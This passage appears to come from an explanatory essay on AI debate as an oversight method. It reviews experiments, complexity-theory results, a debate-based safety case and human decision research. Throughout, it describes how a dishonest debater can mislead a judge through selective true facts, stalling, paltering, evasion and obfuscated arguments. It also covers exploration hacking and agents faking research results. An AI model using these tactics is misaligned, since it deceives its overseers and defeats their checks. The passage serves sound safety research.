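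The size of this advantage is hard to judge, though, because the debater that chose its side always spoke first. The fictional judge often led it to choose the side it didn't believe, which left the second speaker with the side that the real judge may have favoured. Having each model take a turn at opening doesn't fix this if both choose the same side.

### Maybe the judge already agreed

Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the central hope of AI debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's verdicts suggest a less favorable explanation.

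For each question, the researchers checked how often the judge picked the same side across repeated trials with different debaters:

| Format | Verdicts per question | How often the judge picked its more frequent side | What a coin toss would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

(The last column is a calculation from the number of verdicts. Even a coin lands on one side more often than the other in a short run.)

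In the simultaneous debates, both models in each pair argued both sides of every question. The judge mostly picked the same side regardless of which model defended it, so it can't have been favoring the better debater. Carro and her co-authors say the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

The judge and the debaters quite likely tend to have the same beliefs, since they are all chatbots from large American companies and the consistency test removed the questions that any of them wavered on. One of the remaining questions is about a court judge who is offered a large sum of money to let a guilty defendant go. Another is about whether to make fun of the height of someone who can't reach the top shelf in a grocery store. A model that argues against taking the bribe is arguing for what it believes and will probably win, but it would win just as easily if it believed nothing.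 The quality ratings have the same weakness. If all four models oppose the bribe, then every argument "against the model's belief" on this question is an argument for taking it, and the ratings can't separate the effect of insincerity from the effect of having a bad case.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by asking the judge for its own view before the debate, then looking at the questions on which it disagrees with the debater. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* argues that researchers have to measure the judge's initial view even when there is an answer key. In one of its tests, GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time after reading the debates, but it had already been right 84.9% of the time before reading them.

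Until someone runs this check on Carro's questions, her results are weak evidence that sincerity helps a debater win. The finding about which side models choose is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts.

### Debaters who both expect to win

A debater's confidence might also seem to show what it believes. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked ten models how confident they were during debates.

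The models argued assigned sides on six policy motions adapted from a world championship for school debaters. Each gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model "bet" between 0 and 100 on its chances of winning and wrote down its reasons, and its opponent saw neither. Each model made its first bet before seeing any of its opponent's arguments.

Only one side can win, so accurate estimates of the two sides' chances should add up to about 100%, and the average bet across all debaters should be 50. The average was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 at the end, so hearing the other side's case made the models more confident, on average, that they would win.

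Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, which rules out the excuse that a model knew it was the stronger debater:

| Set-up (60 debates each) | Average opening bet | Average final bet | Debates in which both sides ended above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
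| Copies, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Each model in the third row was told in its prompt that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The opening bets averaged exactly 50%, but two speeches later the average had risen by seven points.

These bets may not be probabilities. The prompt encouraged the models to treat them as dollar amounts, and a gambler offered even odds who thinks he has a 60% chance of winning might stake much more than 60% of his money. The average of 50.0 in the third row suggests that the models treated the number as a probability, at least when the prompt gave them a probability. The paper also doesn't report who was right, because its panel of AI judges was unreliable and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. Those judges sided with the opposition about 70% of the time, so many of the models proposing a motion should have bet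 well below 50.

People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did. Instructing the models to also think through why their opponent might win limited the rise in their confidence over the debate to about three points.

A bet on winning is a prediction about the judge and doesn't show whether the model believes the motion. A lawyer can be sure of an acquittal while also being sure that her client is guilty. But the results count against any format that relies on debaters to notice when they are losing and concede, and a judge shouldn't give much weight to how certain a debater sounds. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better at judging their chances of winning.

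### People come to believe their assigned side

If sides are assigned, one might expect human debaters to keep their real opinions separate from their speeches. Often they don't quite manage it.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a topical motion. People who choose to argue for a position usually believe it already. With random assignment, any difference in belief between the two sides afterwards must come from the assignment.

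Debaters' beliefs about relevant facts shifted towards what suited their side, and they became more confident in their position. The 2019 version of *Self-Persuasion* also reports that they became more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side. The researchers paid participants for truthful answers, so debaters had a reason to give their own views on the questionnaire rather than keep arguing their side.

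The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, and even when the payment for accuracy was ten times larger. If the debaters had merely been exaggerating, more money should have brought their answers closer to their real opinions. It seems more likely that preparing to persuade others had changed those opinions.

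This gives some support to the critics of the 1950s who worried that students would start to believe what they were told to argue about China, although students on the other side would have moved the other way. It also makes the distinction between assigned and sincere argument less clear. A debater who comes to believe a randomly assigned side isn't lying when defending it, but the audience can't treat that conviction as evidence about the motion, because it came from the random assignment.

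It isn't clear whether language models also come to believe the positions they argue for. Carro and colleagues measured their models' beliefs before the debates, so their data can't show whether three rounds of arguing for the bribe made a model more favorable toward bribery. The rising bets in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment look a bit like self-persuasion, but the bets were about who would win, not who was right.

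### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Organisations that worry about groupthink sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group is about to decide. This is the human version of open debate, in which one party says what it thinks and another has to oppose it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an appointed devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees.

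Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a case, and was told after the first ballot that two other group members also favored a low award. Person B either agreed or argued for a high award. When B dissented, the participant was told either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B did not exist. The experimenters had programmed all the messages in advance, and the dissenting arguments were word for word the same in both conditions. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these and sorted them into the participants' own ideas and paraphrases of what others had said.

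The devil's advocate mainly led people to think up more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and rated the solutions people came up with, and varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion. Some groups knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some didn't know the advocate's opinion. The authentic dissenter still did better than the devil's advocates. Since some of those advocates were known to believe what they were saying, belief alone doesn't explain the difference. Playing a role seems to weaken the effect of dissent even when the role matches the speaker's opinion.

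In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that a person who truly believes something different stimulates your thinking, whereas you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

These experiments measured how people think, not whether they reach the right answer, and Nemeth's participants belonged to a group with a view to defend, whereas a judge in an AI debate ideally has none. Still, the result is a concern for AI debate because the arguments were identical. Debaters can be excused for saying things they don't believe only if judges know that the sides are assigned. But if human or AI judges respond as Nemeth's participants did, telling them this may make them think less hard about the arguments they most need to consider. This would be easy to test by giving several groups of judges the same transcript,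 telling each group a different story about how the debaters got their sides, and comparing the verdicts.

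## Why rewarding the winner could favour the truth

Researchers have proved several results about when telling the truth should be the best way to win a debate, even for debaters who care only about winning, but the proofs rest on strong assumptions.

### The claim and its premises

Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They call this their "central claim" and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they also hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. A debater who lies gives the opponent something to expose, and the opponent gains whatever the liar loses. If exposure is likely enough, the liar would have done better by telling the truth,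 so the lie can't be part of an equilibrium.

This argument has at least five premises:

- False answers are harder to defend than to attack.
- The debaters are about equally able, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Having one model play both sides mostly takes care of this. Irving and his co-authors also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output). This would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of a judge.
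- The debaters don't collude. The 2018 paper considers rewarding both of them for being honest, which sounds less like training for deception. But nobody had an independent definition of honesty to base the reward on, and the debaters could have earned it by telling lies that agreed with each other.
- The judge can settle the last small dispute. In a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, that dispute may involve terms the judge has never seen. A judge can sometimes check that a conclusion follows from agreed statements without knowing what the terms mean, but the paper expects readers to feel uneasy about relying on this.
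- Training reaches the equilibrium and stays there. The debaters might both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first one that starts lying again.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the opponent and the judge. Suppose that the opponent finds the flaw in a false answer with probability $d$, and that the judge recognises the flaw, once the opponent has pointed it out, with probability $r$. If either of them fails, the judge accepts the false answer, which therefore wins with probability $1 - dr$. Suppose also that two truthful debaters each have an even chance of winning, and so do two liars. A debater's chances are then:

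| | Against a truthful opponent | Against a lying opponent |
|---|---|---|
| $d = r = 0.9$, tells the truth | 50% | 81% |
| $d = r = 0.9$, lies | 19% | 50% |
| $d = r = 0.7$, tells the truth | 50% | 49% |
| $d = r = 0.7$, lies | 51% | 50% |

Whatever the opponent does, telling the truth is the better strategy in the first case and lying is better in the second, even though in the second the opponent usually finds the flaw and the judge usually recognises it. Lying is better whenever $dr$ is below one half. If the judge recognises only half of the flaws, honesty has no advantage even when the opponent finds every one. The calculation overstates how well honesty does, because it ignores the possibility that a debater will invent a flaw in a true answer and the judge will believe it.

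Debate's success on hard questions therefore depends on keeping both probabilities high. $r$ may be high because the judge has to rule only on the small piece of the question that the debaters still dispute at the end.

### How a limited judge can settle a huge question

Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge doesn't want to count them, and asks Alice to split her claim in two. She says that there are 95 primes up to 500 and 75 above it. These add up to 170, so at least one must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to the second. Alice then has to split that claim as well. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

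The judge never looks at the half that Bob passes over, and does not need to, because Bob has a reason to choose the half that is worst for Alice. If Alice's total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong however she splits it, and a competent Bob will choose a wrong one. If her total is right, she can give the true numbers every time, and Bob has nothing false to point to. A debate over all the numbers with up to 100 digits would take about 333 rounds, while no computer could ever go through them one by one.

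Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater supplies evidence that the judge only has to check, the judge can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles such as large sudokus, where checking a solution is easy but finding one may not be. When Bob can reply, the judge should accept Alice's answer to a question $q$ if

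$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

In words, there is something Alice can say ($x$) such that, whatever Bob replies ($y$), the judge still says yes. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "whatever". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than P or NP, but nobody has proved it.

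Irving and his co-authors call these results analogies. The judge in the theorem never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could point to the wrong half of Alice's claim only because he knew how many primes each half contained, and merely suspecting that 170 was too high would not have been enough.

The method also has trouble with arguments that involve chance. Suppose the question is how a storm will develop, and Alice presents a simulation with random variation at each step. She could pick the variations so that every step looks plausible but the storm ends up somewhere it would almost never go. Bob would then have no bad step to point out, so he couldn't win that way.

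### Debaters with limited computing power

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single AI system can also convince a limited judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE. But his method requires a mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem fails when the computation depends on a black box, something one can question but can't look inside. Debate between competing systems avoids this limitation.

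The main purpose of doubly-efficient debate is to drop the assumption that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even if the liar has no limit. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob either accepts it or names one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. An honest Bob has to be able to redo Alice's work, but he never needs to do much more. The amount of human judgement doesn't grow with the length of the task. If the task is to draft a contract, a person would look at the same small number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

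People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version works with probabilities. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent challenges the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

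This version saves work only if small changes in how people answer don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number $K$, and the number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$. If $K$ doesn't grow with the length of the task, neither does the number of judgements. But with the constants in the published protocol, settling a single challenge would take about 20 million judgements even if $K$ were 1. Those constants come from a proof, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer judgements.

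Two other conditions are harder to meet. Alice has to write out an argument that people could in principle have checked from start to finish, which excludes conclusions that a model reaches through reasoning nobody could follow. Both debaters also need to predict human judgement very accurately, and that judgement can be noisy but must not be systematically wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. The whole computation can be represented as a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then its output and its two inputs. With $m$ gates, naming one takes $\log_2 m$ bits (ones and zeros), so the judge reads about $\log_2 m + 3$ bits.

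The paper puts this at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But that is close to the minimum for any problem in which every bit of the input can matter, and harder problems can take more. By the paper's formula, a circuit with a trillion gates would take 43 bits. That is still tiny compared with a trillion steps, and the same approach covers essentially everything that debate can decide efficiently.

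However, the debaters again have unlimited computing power, and they know exactly how the judge works. Reading a single bit is much easier than deciding whether a study has a methodological flaw, so the result is little help in estimating how many hours a human judge would need. The paper lists as an open question whether debates between real language models would need so little reading.

### Arguments that can survive a few errors

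A debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the flaw in the argument for it. This was a serious problem for earlier versions of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which such a debater can still win.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support a statistical assumption, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim by picking one of the 66 at random. Alice then has to defend her claim about that paper by breaking it into smaller claims, and Bob picks one of those. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge directly.

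If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses. She therefore has to find arguments that would survive a few errors. This seems reasonable when each step depends on fallible human judgement, but some correct arguments also lose, such as a long proof that fails if any step is wrong.

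Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is about 4 for the claim about 66 papers. Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least $1/\rho$ at each level, so after $d$ levels of breaking claims down it is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With three levels and $\rho = 4$, that minimum is only 1 in 64, but about 190 repetitions would catch a false answer 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean checking 99³, or nearly a million, claims.

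Under these rules, an honest Alice who can find a robust argument and answer each of its parts always wins, and a Bob who follows the rules almost always catches a false answer if they repeat the debate often enough. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. This is much better than relying on the debaters to settle on the right equilibrium. The researchers also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box.

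Arguments that tolerate errors may not need an opponent, though. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that it is realistic to assume two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They designed proofs that use a single AI system, for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. The judge can spot-check such a computation without a second debater. However, Li and colleagues note that this requires a full description of the computation in advance, while debaters can decide how to break a question down as they go. Nobody could write that description beforehand for a social science research project, for example.

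### The economists' case for advocates

Economists have asked a similar question about lobbyists, litigants and sellers. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The information in their model is verifiable, so the parties can withhold a fact but can't invent one.

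Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what the parties want and which facts matter. For example, a car buyer who knows that the seller has safety test results can treat silence as a sign of a bad result. Sellers with mediocre results then have a reason to publish them, so that buyers don't assume worse. The listener in Yudkowsky's diamond auction made the same kind of inference when the arguer never mentioned shininess.

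Competition is generally not enough to bring out the truth if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. Two manufacturers whose cars share a defect will both keep quiet about it, and a buyer who doesn't know that such defects exist won't ask. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for the decision-maker's weaknesses. A zero-sum reward gives debaters opposed interests, because any fact that hurts one of them helps the other. This is encouraging for AI debate, but only where claims can be verified, and unlike the pixels in the 2018 experiment, most sentences can't be.

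In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made a different case for partisans, based on the incentive to look for evidence. Suppose a council hires one investigator to study a proposed bypass and can base her pay only on its final decision. If she finds strong evidence for the bypass and then equally strong evidence against it, the council does what it would have done if she had found nothing. So once she has found evidence on one side, she has no reason to look for evidence on the other, and she may even want to hide what she finds. Two advocates, each paid if the decision goes their way, both have a reason to keep looking.

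The case for advocates is weaker if the council can observe the investigator's effort or pay her directly for each useful piece of evidence. In AI debate, the debaters' reward depends only on the verdict, so the argument seems to apply quite well. But it is an argument for giving the debaters opposing sides. If both can choose the same answer, as the 2018 rules allow, neither may have much reason to look for evidence against it.

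### From winning debates to being honest

These results assume that debaters try to win, that the judge is usually right about small questions, and that arguments break down into such questions. They don't assume that debaters are sincere. Bob can pick a paper at random without having an opinion about it, and the advocate who argues against the bypass may privately want it built. A model that deliberately loses is therefore a bigger problem for this theory than one that argues for something it doesn't believe.

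Going from "this model wins debates" to "this model is honest" takes many more steps. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to write them all down in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent to do AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

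"Honest" in this sketch means that the agent gives correct answers, whether or not it believes them. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. Any agent that plays the game that well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

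The first claim could fail if the agent avoids trying certain moves during training. For instance, it might never use a strong counterargument, in order to keep people from learning about it, so training never rewards that argument. The researchers call this exploration hacking. They want guarantees that the agent isn't passing up large rewards this way, but they say nobody currently knows how to get such guarantees.

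For the second claim, they imagine a process far too large to run, in which debaters make every possible argument and counterargument and judges assess every branch. The safety case has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and also show that those answers are true. Showing that they are true requires judges without serious systematic errors, because random errors should average out over training but a shared bias won't. It also requires that small changes in the judges' answers leave the conclusion unchanged, but the researchers left the sketch's box for evidence of this blank.

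They wrote the sketch with a particular protocol in mind. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presented that protocol soon afterwards. In it, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, Bob gives a probability for each, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. The original proof contained an error in how it defined an argument's sensitivity to small changes. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. A developer who had relied on the original proof would have had an undetected flaw in its safety case for about a year.

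The third claim depends on the company continuing to train the agent on debates about its work while using it. The fourth depends on limiting what the agent can do. If, to use made-up numbers, the agent takes 5,000 actions in a run and one in a thousand is bad, it takes about five bad actions. The researchers assume that each does as much damage as possible. The argument works if successful sabotage would require many more than five bad actions and the agent can't continue a plan from one run to the next. The company resets the datacentre to prevent the agent from continuing a plan in this way.

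Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. Even with all its gaps filled, it would cover only settings where a few bad actions can't do much harm, and they doubt the most dangerous systems will be used in such settings.

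## How a debater can win without being right

A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false, or by making false statements that are very hard to find or take too long to refute. Either tactic can stop debate from working as it should in theory, where a liar loses because the opponent points out a false statement and the judge recognises it.

### Choosing which true facts to reveal

In the 2018 digit experiment, debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turned this set-up into a mathematical model called feature debate. The world is a list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters know the value of every feature and take turns revealing one at a time for a fixed number of rounds. The judge updates correctly on what they reveal. The model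 leaves out lies, on the grounds that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge could check it.

For example, suppose that a bank wants to know whether a firm will repay a loan, and that ten yes-or-no facts about the firm are relevant. With made-up numbers, each favourable fact doubles the odds of repayment and each unfavourable one halves them. The judge starts at 50%. Six of the facts are favourable and four are unfavourable, so someone who knew all ten would put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. Alice argues that the firm will repay and Bob argues that it won't:

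| Rounds | Favourable facts revealed | Unfavourable facts revealed | Judge's probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 80% |

Bob runs out of unfavourable facts after the fourth round and fills his remaining turns with irrelevant ones. If the bank allows only two rounds, the judge ends the debate with the same view she started with, although nobody has lied. Remembering that both debaters are picking their facts wouldn't help her, because she would also have heard two facts on each side about a firm with four favourable facts and six unfavourable ones.

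The size of the judge's error depends on which facts the debaters didn't get to. After two rounds, Alice has four facts left and Bob has two, so the judge's odds are too low by a factor of four. The judge doesn't know this, but if both sides lead with their strongest facts, she can work out how large her error could be. Each of the six remaining facts can at most double or halve the odds, so if they all pointed the same way, the correct probability could be as low as 1.5% or as high as 98.5%. If the last facts she heard had shifted the odds by only 10% each, the range would be 36% to 64%, so a debater whose last argument was weak probably hasn't left out much.

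Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal debaters give the right answer if each has at least as many turns as there are relevant features. Either debater could then reveal every feature alone, so the other gains nothing by hiding one. With one turn fewer, the answer can be as wrong as possible.

That condition is strict, but a debate can get close to the truth sooner if a few features matter much more than the rest. In one version of the model, the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. Each turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature's value. The proof implies that 15 rounds are enough to reduce the error in the answer to about 11% of the possible range, and 55 rounds to 0.6%.

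The paper leaves open which real debates resemble these cases. To decide how many rounds to allow, the bank would need some idea of how many facts matter, which may be part of what it wants to find out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) also points out that a judge could reach the same correct verdict after the debaters showed it different sets of true claims.

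### Confusing the judge and playing for time

Some questions are harder to argue from one side than from the other. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts work. All ten do, but the judge initially gives each part an even chance. Alice, who says the machine works, has to show the judge that every part works, while Bob, who says it doesn't, only has to avoid helping her. After she has shown that five parts work, the judge still gives the machine only a 1 in 32 chance of working.

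On other questions, the judge may keep changing her mind until the debate ends. For example, each amendment to a contract might reverse the one before, so that a clause is in force only if the number of amendments is even. A judge who thinks further amendments are unlikely will feel confident after hearing about each one, then switch sides when she hears about the next, so whichever debater speaks last wins.

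A debater who is losing can also stall. In the model, he raises a problem that looks fatal but has a fix, and his opponent has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In the 2018 holiday debate, the problem was that a passport wouldn't arrive in time, and the fix was to expedite it. A debater with ten objections like this could fill a ten-round debate without touching the main question. The stalling is even worse if each objection takes several turns to answer. Eventually the judge runs out of patience and goes with her first impression.

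Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes much when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If the judge ends at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, at least one of those figures must be off by 20 points or more. But passing this check doesn't prove much. In the loan example, the order makes no difference, and the judge is still 30 points off after two rounds.

### Misleading with true statements

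The debaters in the loan example left the judge no wiser, but true statements can also make someone believe something false. Doing this deliberately is called paltering. An estate agent who knows that a basement floods every spring might tell a buyer in August that it was dry yesterday.

*Truth and Deception* (2026) notes that perjury can depend on whether a statement was literally false, even if it fooled nobody, while consumer protection law recognises that a seller can mislead through omission or selective emphasis. The paper distinguishes lying from deception. A lie departs from what the agreed language prescribes, whereas deception also depends on what the listener expects. If everyone knows that a seller adds 10% to every figure, his figures are false but deceive no one. If customers expect the same exaggeration from an honest seller, his true figures will mislead them. An honest AI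 debater could similarly mislead a judge who discounts everything both sides say because one of them may be lying.

A rule against false statements therefore doesn't stop paltering. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe meeting this problem in debates they ran between people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters argued about short but tricky physics questions, and one of them had to defend a clearly worse answer. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

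The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. In the ice cube case, the water level stays the same because a floating cube pushes aside its own weight in water and then melts into that same weight. But a debater could say that the bubble makes the cube bigger, that the air escapes when the ice melts, and that the meltwater takes up less space than the ice did. These claims are all true, and together they seem to show that the level falls.

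Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking a misleading argument instead of presenting their own, so Barnes and colleagues had each debater present an argument and attack the other's.

This didn't fully solve the problem, because their rules also made the debaters pick a single claim to argue about next. If every claim is true, the honest debater has none to challenge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the fix, which was to add a question to every round asking which answer is better, given everything in that round. The honest debater can pick that question and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion. However, Kovařík and Carey warn that a debate about whether someone is arguing fairly may be even harder to judge than the original question.

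### Evasion and cross-examination

In OpenAI's early debates, which had little structure, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour weren't reliable.

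Under the new rules, each debater made a few short claims per round and the opponent could object to them. The next round was about one disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters could still exploit vague wording. For example, a debater who says the ice "displaces more" can later claim to have meant by volume or by weight, whichever is convenient.

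Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to what came later. If its answer conflicts with what the debater says now, the opponent can quote both to the judge. The dishonest debater can avoid contradictions by working out every detail in advance, but the honest debater can then look for the flaw in a definite argument.

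No one can save a copy of a person, so in one version of the human game a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions. The researchers thought cross-examination helped in practice.

Debaters could also gain by exaggerating how sure they were. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the truth, the exaggeration wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano fixed this with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their real probability. Under a logarithmic rule, this exaggeration gains about 0.02 points if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points if it is false, so it loses on average.

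### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but it doesn't help against a debater who commits to every detail of a long, mistaken argument when neither side knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem, and none of their rules solved it.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime. Quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors. The honest debater runs one and reports that RSA-2048 has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but to know which one to attack, she would need to know roughly where the factors are, and finding them is extremely hard.

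In this case, the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that mistakes are much easier to find in her proof than in her opponent's, so the example isn't very worrying on its own. But such arguments can be built with a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion F, a dishonest debater picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true. He then claims that A is true and that A implies F. In formal logic, exactly one of these claims is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. He can then split each claim into two more in a similar way. After ten levels of splitting, he has 1,024 claims, and only one is false. He doesn't know which one, and an opponent who challenges a claim at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

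The debater would look for a relevant claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying. There seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step.

Honest arguments can be long and fragile too, so the judge can't use those traits to tell which debater is lying. Two of the honest physics arguments already had around 30 claims each, with less than half of each argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims. The dishonest debater can also say that an honest argument must contain a mistake he can't locate. The judge therefore hears much the same thing whichever debater is lying. If she checks a claim, it will always be true in the honest argument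 and almost always true in the dishonest one.

The honest debater could explain why the opponent's argument is suspicious, but this may not work if her suspicion comes from experience. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that a certain approach makes things messy without being able to justify this to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of their answers to many more questions than they could answer with a full written argument that a layperson could check.

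The evidence comes from a small group of people who had thought about the same few questions for a long time and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the problem also undermines the theory. With cross-examination and unlimited computing power, debate could in principle settle even some questions whose full arguments are exponentially long. With realistic limits on the debaters, Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified by writing out and checking the whole argument, which removes much of the advantage of having a debate.

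### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes who has to find the mistake. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question, and Bob, the estimator, gives his own probability for the answer.
2. Alice breaks the question down into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely different combinations of them are.
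4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice gains if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if it is wrong in the other direction. Bob gets the opposite reward. The protocol checks each of Bob's early estimates against what he says in the next round, and checks his last estimate against the human's judgement. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so Alice can recover anything that Bob's lies made her lose earlier.

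Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten claims, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older game, Bob had to name the false claim and would usually have picked a true one. Now he can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is zero, so the false answer no longer wins when neither debater can find the flaw.

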